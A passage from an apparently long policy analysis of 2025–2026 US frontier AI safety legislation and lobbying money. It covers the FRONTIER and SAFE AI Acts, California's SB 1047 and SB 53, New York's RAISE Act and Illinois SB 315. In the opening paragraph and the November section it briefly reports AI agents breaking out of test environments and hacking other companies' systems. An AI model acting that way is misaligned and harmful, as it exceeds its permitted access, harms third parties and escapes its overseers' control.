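Pressure grew further in September. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and companies disclosed more cases of agents breaking into outside systems. On 16 September ten House members, including three Republicans (Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania), wrote to House leaders asking for urgent legislation. The members described the incidents as "warning shots", as quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

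Subramanyam asked for the containment language a month after a specific failure became public. The July bill had not explicitly addressed that failure, and the language fits it more closely than it fits any donor's known demand. This sequence supports the view that the failure prompted his request, although politicians can always cite an incident to justify something they already wanted.

The incidents did not get a bill passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was apparently not among the 11, since the LegiScan record shows no action after its referral to committee on 23 July. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking normally requires that no senator object, so one senator can stop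 a bill without the others having to vote on it.

Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" that month, then on 29 September signed an accord on frontier model safety with the heads of the leading AI companies. His shift in tone followed weeks of alarming news, and Leading the Future's main super PAC took in no new donations that quarter, so the news explains the shift better than the network's money does. The accord is voluntary, as the June reviews were. Across four executive steps in ten months, the White House imposed no binding safety duty on any developer. The industry's donors wanted this outcome, and Trump had favoured it before most of them gave him anything.

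Before the summer, deadlock in Congress probably hurt the industry more than it helped, because the state laws stayed in force. As the bills under discussion grew stricter, deadlock became a better outcome for the industry than it had been in June.

### November's two bills

Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of the updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, 16 days after the election. Her revisions would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, which the July bill would have barred, and would add corrective orders.

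Both revisions make the federal rules more binding. If those rules were a minimum that states could exceed, New York could require developers to report safeguard failures that caused no harm. The July bill would have blocked that requirement. Corrective orders would add to the bill's emergency power, which covers only imminent catastrophic risks. If the orders can address ordinary weaknesses, the government could act on a poor safeguard before it led to an emergency.

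Trahan changed her position on preemption more clearly than any other leading sponsor, and several possible causes came before the change. ARI's ads began in June. ARI asked for more in its statement on the July bill, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September ARI (2026) and its allies asked the Senate for a federal floor. If political money influenced Trahan, it probably came from the safety side. But the ads had been running for seven weeks when she introduced a bill that still contained a ceiling, and she kept the ceiling through the breach and the September warnings.

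Control of Congress changed just before the revision. Until 3 November any House bill needed the consent of Republican leaders, and a ceiling was the part of the bargain that Republicans and the industry valued. After the election Trahan could expect her own party to run the committees and had less reason to accept a ceiling. The ads and the incidents may have persuaded her that a floor was better, but the election made it practical to propose one. Her revision may also be an opening position for negotiation, in which case the ceiling could return when she needs Republican votes.

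Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy of Utah announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office, and complained of companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

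Maloy, the only Republican of the three, is the best evidence that safety money had an effect. In May 2025 she voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium. Five months after Public First ran ads for her, she sponsored a bill that closely matched the positions of the network's founders. She appears to have changed her position after receiving support.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Nearly every House Republican voted for the budget bill, and at least one, Greene, admitted she hadn't noticed the ban in it. The breach, the September warnings and the election all came between the ads and the outline. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had also been defending state AI laws, and Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. For comparison, Moran's shutdown bill came days after the breach. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus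 amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he was also one of the seven Republicans in a new House caucus on AI safety, which has 26 founding members and also gave the incidents as its reason for forming. If members joined the caucus at the same rate with or without Public First's help, the money would explain very little, but nobody seems to have compared the rates yet.

Obernolte's position also changed, and donations don't easily explain why. In 2025 he backed a moratorium on state AI laws that would have put nothing in their place. A year later he was lead sponsor of a bill that paired preemption with audits and emergency orders. He still wanted a national standard but was now willing to offer much more for it. The Senate's rules may have influenced him more than either network did. After the 99 to 1 vote, anyone who wanted preemption needed 60 senators, including Democrats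 who would demand safety duties in return. Mythos then strengthened the case for those duties.

Blackburn moved back towards preemption. Soon after the president's December 2025 order, she published a plan for a single federal rulebook, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, with protections for children and creators. The plan's timing and title make loyalty to the president a more natural explanation than industry money. The plan is also consistent with her position in June 2025, when she was willing to accept a weaker ban on state AI laws as long as it protected the groups she cared about.

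### The lame-duck session and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Leaders could attach an AI clause to a year-end bill, as Scalise tried to do in 2025, but a bill that no committee has voted on is a poor candidate for this.

Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith and her co-authors expect this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. She published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks before the election, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had also worked with Blackburn to remove the moratorium in 2025, so her position predates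 both super PAC networks.

A Democratic majority still can't pass a strict law alone. Democrats had 47 senators and flipped at least seven seats, which leaves them several votes short of the 60 they need. Trump can also veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. He wants preemption and the Democratic sponsors want binding duties, so any law in 2027 will probably trade preemption for binding duties.

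The industry can stop a federal floor, meaning minimum safety rules that states could exceed, if just 41 senators refuse to end debate. Most Republicans have no record of supporting such a floor, so Leading the Future's remaining $20 million is more useful than its election record suggests. The same Senate rule protects the states, because 41 Democrats could block a federal ceiling on state rules. Money would matter most with the few Republicans who might supply the last votes for a compromise, and with the staff who write its preemption clause.

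## Whether money changed the content of state laws

Congress has not passed an AI safety law, so money could have changed binding duties only in the three states that have one. California and New York legislators published several drafts of their bills, and comparing the drafts shows when each duty was added, narrowed or removed. It is much harder to find out who asked for each change.

### California's first attempt

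In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The California Legislature passed it in August. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They would also have had to test, before release, whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued for damages as well as fines.

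Amendments both strengthened and weakened the bill before it passed. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, proposed yearly outside audits from 2028, and the final bill moved the start date up to 2026. According to Bustamante, Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and a penalty for perjury in mid-August, after advice from the industry. The bill kept an oversight board.

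OpenAI still opposed the bill (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), as did Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models above a computing threshold, and it reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That objection can't explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. He also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards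 to even the most basic uses of a large model, and SB 53 addressed that complaint by requiring much less.

The veto of SB 1047 followed what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. Google reported nearly $11 million of lobbying in California between July and September 2024, but most of it probably had little to do with the bill. The company had reported $6.2 million in the whole period from 2005 to 2023, and LAist reports that it increased its spending mainly to fight bills that would have made it pay for journalism.

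### How SB 53 shrank

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy, which they published in June 2025. Wiener used it to rewrite SB 53. When the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, not AI safety plans. When Wiener announced the new version in July, he stressed that it contained "no liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

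The ban on dangerous releases and the duty to be able to shut a model down were already gone when an Assembly committee made the bill stricter. The committee added yearly audits from 2030 and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut a model down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Amendments on 29 August and 5 September cut the bill back again. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final Assembly vote, lists 13 recent changes.

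| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the late cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
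| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Same deadlines, but fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

Nearly all 13 changes made the bill less binding. The main exception required frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish a short report. The September text also lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50, after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener at a hearing why the number was so high.

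The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the audits. The July draft required a developer to report any theft of model weights. The signed law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

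The fines are harder to compare. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation, 100 times the maximum under SB 53. But that fine would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent danger. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer merely for failing to publish a required document or follow its own safety framework.

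### Who asked for the cuts

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made individual edits, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions".

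In a letter, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required in safety frameworks and for accepting summaries in transparency reports, so he had probably made those two changes at the industry's request. The three groups still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, objected to special whistleblower rules and thought $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, but they didn't get any of the further changes they sought.

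In their letter, they also asked for the law to cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size. That would have applied the rules to more companies, so not everything the industry wanted would have weakened the bill.

Anthropic was the only large developer to publicly support SB 53. It argued in a letter that the bill would turn its own and its competitors' voluntary practices into legal duties, so that no company could gain an advantage by abandoning them. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state rules. Google took no public position. Meta set up a super PAC to resist regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz was funding Leading the Future.

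The legislature went against the experts' report on two of the most important changes. The report recommended third-party assessment, and the Assembly committee had added audits for that reason, but the September amendments deleted them. The report also cautioned against thresholds based on the size of a company, because small firms can build powerful models. The amendments nonetheless raised the revenue threshold fivefold, though Anthropic supported that change.

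A better explanation for dropping the audits than the state's budget is that Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and Newsom had vetoed his previous bill. The budget is a poor explanation because developers would have hired the auditors. After the cuts, the registered opposition was small. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists eight opponents in September 2025, compared with the 165 reported for SB 1047. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

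### New York's two rewrites

New York's law went through a similar process, but in two stages. In March 2025 state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. Both chambers passed an amended text in June (also printed by the New York State Senate). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and they did in a second bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026).

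| Subject | March 2025 draft | Passed in June 2025 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
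| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No section on them | No section on them |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Maximum fine | 5% of computing cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The text passed in June contains neither audits nor whistleblower protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that legislators had already removed both. Bores's office thought that state labour law covered most of what the whistleblower section did. Other accounts say the audits were removed later. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), attributes the removal of both provisions to the governor's rewrite. The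 NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that New York initially passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so its money can't have removed audits that were gone by June, although ordinary lobbying could have. Technology companies had been increasing their lobbying on AI in New York since 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July, after the bill had passed.

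### The governor's negotiation

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act. Bloomberg Government reported in *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with almost the exact wording of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. In her approval memo, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the ban on dangerous releases, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. But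 vagueness doesn't explain why she wanted to cut the fines by 90%, because a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million one.

Hochul also had a reason to rewrite the bill that didn't depend on donors. In her statement on the signing, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she praised "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Companies had been complaining about a patchwork of state laws, and a governor might match California's law to weaken the case for federal preemption. Hochul also rewrites bills regularly. She has used this kind of agreement on roughly one in seven bills, more than any previous governor, according to MultiState.

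The legislators won some of their text back. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. They must also describe their safety measures in detail. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce parts of the law and can write further reporting rules, so New York could make some duties stricter without passing another law. Gounardes said he had fought back against "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws".

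Keeping the 72-hour deadline was a limited victory because New York also removed many of the events to which it would have applied. The June text counted the theft of model weights as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law, like California's, counts it only if it results in death or injury.

Switching from computing costs to revenue also changed which companies owe the main duties. The June text would have required a start-up with heavy training costs but little revenue to have a full safety plan before releasing a model. Under the amended law, as in California, that start-up owes only short model reports and incident reports. As computing gets cheaper, the amended law could also cover companies that the June text would have missed. For example, a company with $1 billion in revenue might one day train a frontier model for $50 million, which would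 be too little for the June text to apply.

The rewrite also added requirements to the June text. Large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of risks from their internal use of models, disclose their main owners and help fund the new office. Overall, the rewrite weakened the law's restrictions on releasing dangerous models and reduced the maximum fines, but somewhat strengthened its disclosure requirements.

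Bores negotiated these additions after Leading the Future had named him as a target, so the threat evidently did not make him abandon the bill. It is unknown whether it affected Hochul. Because she could veto the bill, a donor who wanted a weaker law would have gained more by influencing her than by influencing Bores.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois went further than either state on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

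The clause closely resembles one that New York had dropped. In both New York's March 2025 draft and the Illinois law, the duty starts on a fixed date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Illinois also requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns and monthly updates to anyone who reports one, as SB 1047 would have.

The bill passed while the industry's election funds were at their largest. At a committee hearing on 20 May, TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta also opposed the audits, and Andreessen Horowitz was still funding Leading the Future's campaign against separate state laws. The House still passed the bill unanimously.

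OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, although they would have to pay for the audits. This is the clearest difference from SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, and it suggests that audit requirements are more likely to pass when the affected companies don't unite against them. But circumstances had also changed. Anthropic had announced Mythos the month before the hearing, and two other states had already shown that the basic duties were workable. According to StateScoop, Pritzker pointed to the federal government's failure to act.

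Illinois did not reverse the other cuts. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York's amended law, and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). New York's original draft would have allowed a first fine of up to $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing.

### Money for state elections

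Meta has the largest known state election fund aimed at AI policy. According to CalMatters, the company spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, including $20 million for a political committee that supports candidates who favour deregulating AI. It spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials, more than in any other year since it began lobbying them in 2010. Pasadena Now's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil As Big CA Politics Spenders* (2026) reports that big technology companies spent $39 million to influence the state that year, so Meta accounted for about three-quarters of the total.

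The $20 million can't have changed SB 53 by changing who was elected, because California held no regular legislative elections between Meta's announcement and the vote. It could only have worked as a threat or a promise. The timing makes that possible, since Meta and Leading the Future both announced their plans in August 2025, shortly before the final cuts. But lobbyists were also at their busiest then, as they are at the end of every session, so the dates don't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the lobbying.

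Lobbying totals have a similar problem. Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 on lobbying that covered generative AI and the technology budget, according to Route Fifty (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that OpenAI began lobbying California officials only in 2024. More than 50 bills to regulate AI were before the legislature in the session that began that December. Google's and Meta's spending both jumped in the second half of 2025, but Daily Journal (2026) reports that both companies listed a bill to protect children from chatbots among their lobbying targets. Newsom vetoed that bill, saying it could amount to a total ban on AI use by minors.

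The sums Meta's committee spent in Texas and Leading the Future sent to Florida were much smaller. In January 2026, Leading the Future said it would enter state races, though by then it had taken part in only two races, both congressional, according to NOTUS.

There is little evidence that this money made other states drop AI safety bills. The White House, not a super PAC, tried to stop Doug Fiefia's transparency bill in Utah. Colorado postponed its AI law from February to June 2026, but that law deals mainly with discrimination. New York's rewrite also delayed the RAISE Act by more than nine months; it would otherwise have taken effect in March 2026. If election money scared a legislator out of introducing a safety bill, there would be no drafts to compare.

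### Lobbying or ordinary compromise

California's late cuts are the strongest case that money weakened the laws. The cuts came in the last weeks of the session, mostly reduced the burden on developers, and conflicted with the parts of the experts' report on audits and company size. Wiener's office confirmed that tech companies took part in the talks. Without lobbying, the signed law would probably have had larger fines or some form of audit, though Newsom might have insisted on some of the cuts anyway. This evidence concerns lobbyists rather than super PACs, which had barely begun operating.

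Compromise and expert advice explain the earlier step from SB 1047 to the July draft of SB 53 better. The report favoured transparency, and Wiener had good reason to ask for less after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But this explanation overlaps with lobbying. If lobbying contributed to the veto, Wiener was partly responding to the industry when he wrote a bill that Newsom would sign, even if no company asked him for anything.

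The industry's success in New York stemmed from its success in California and should not count as a second, independent one. Hochul started from California's text, so her first proposal already included the concessions that companies had won in Sacramento. Illinois then used both laws as models. One round of lobbying in September 2025 may therefore have lowered the fines in three states, without companies having to win the argument again in New York or Illinois.
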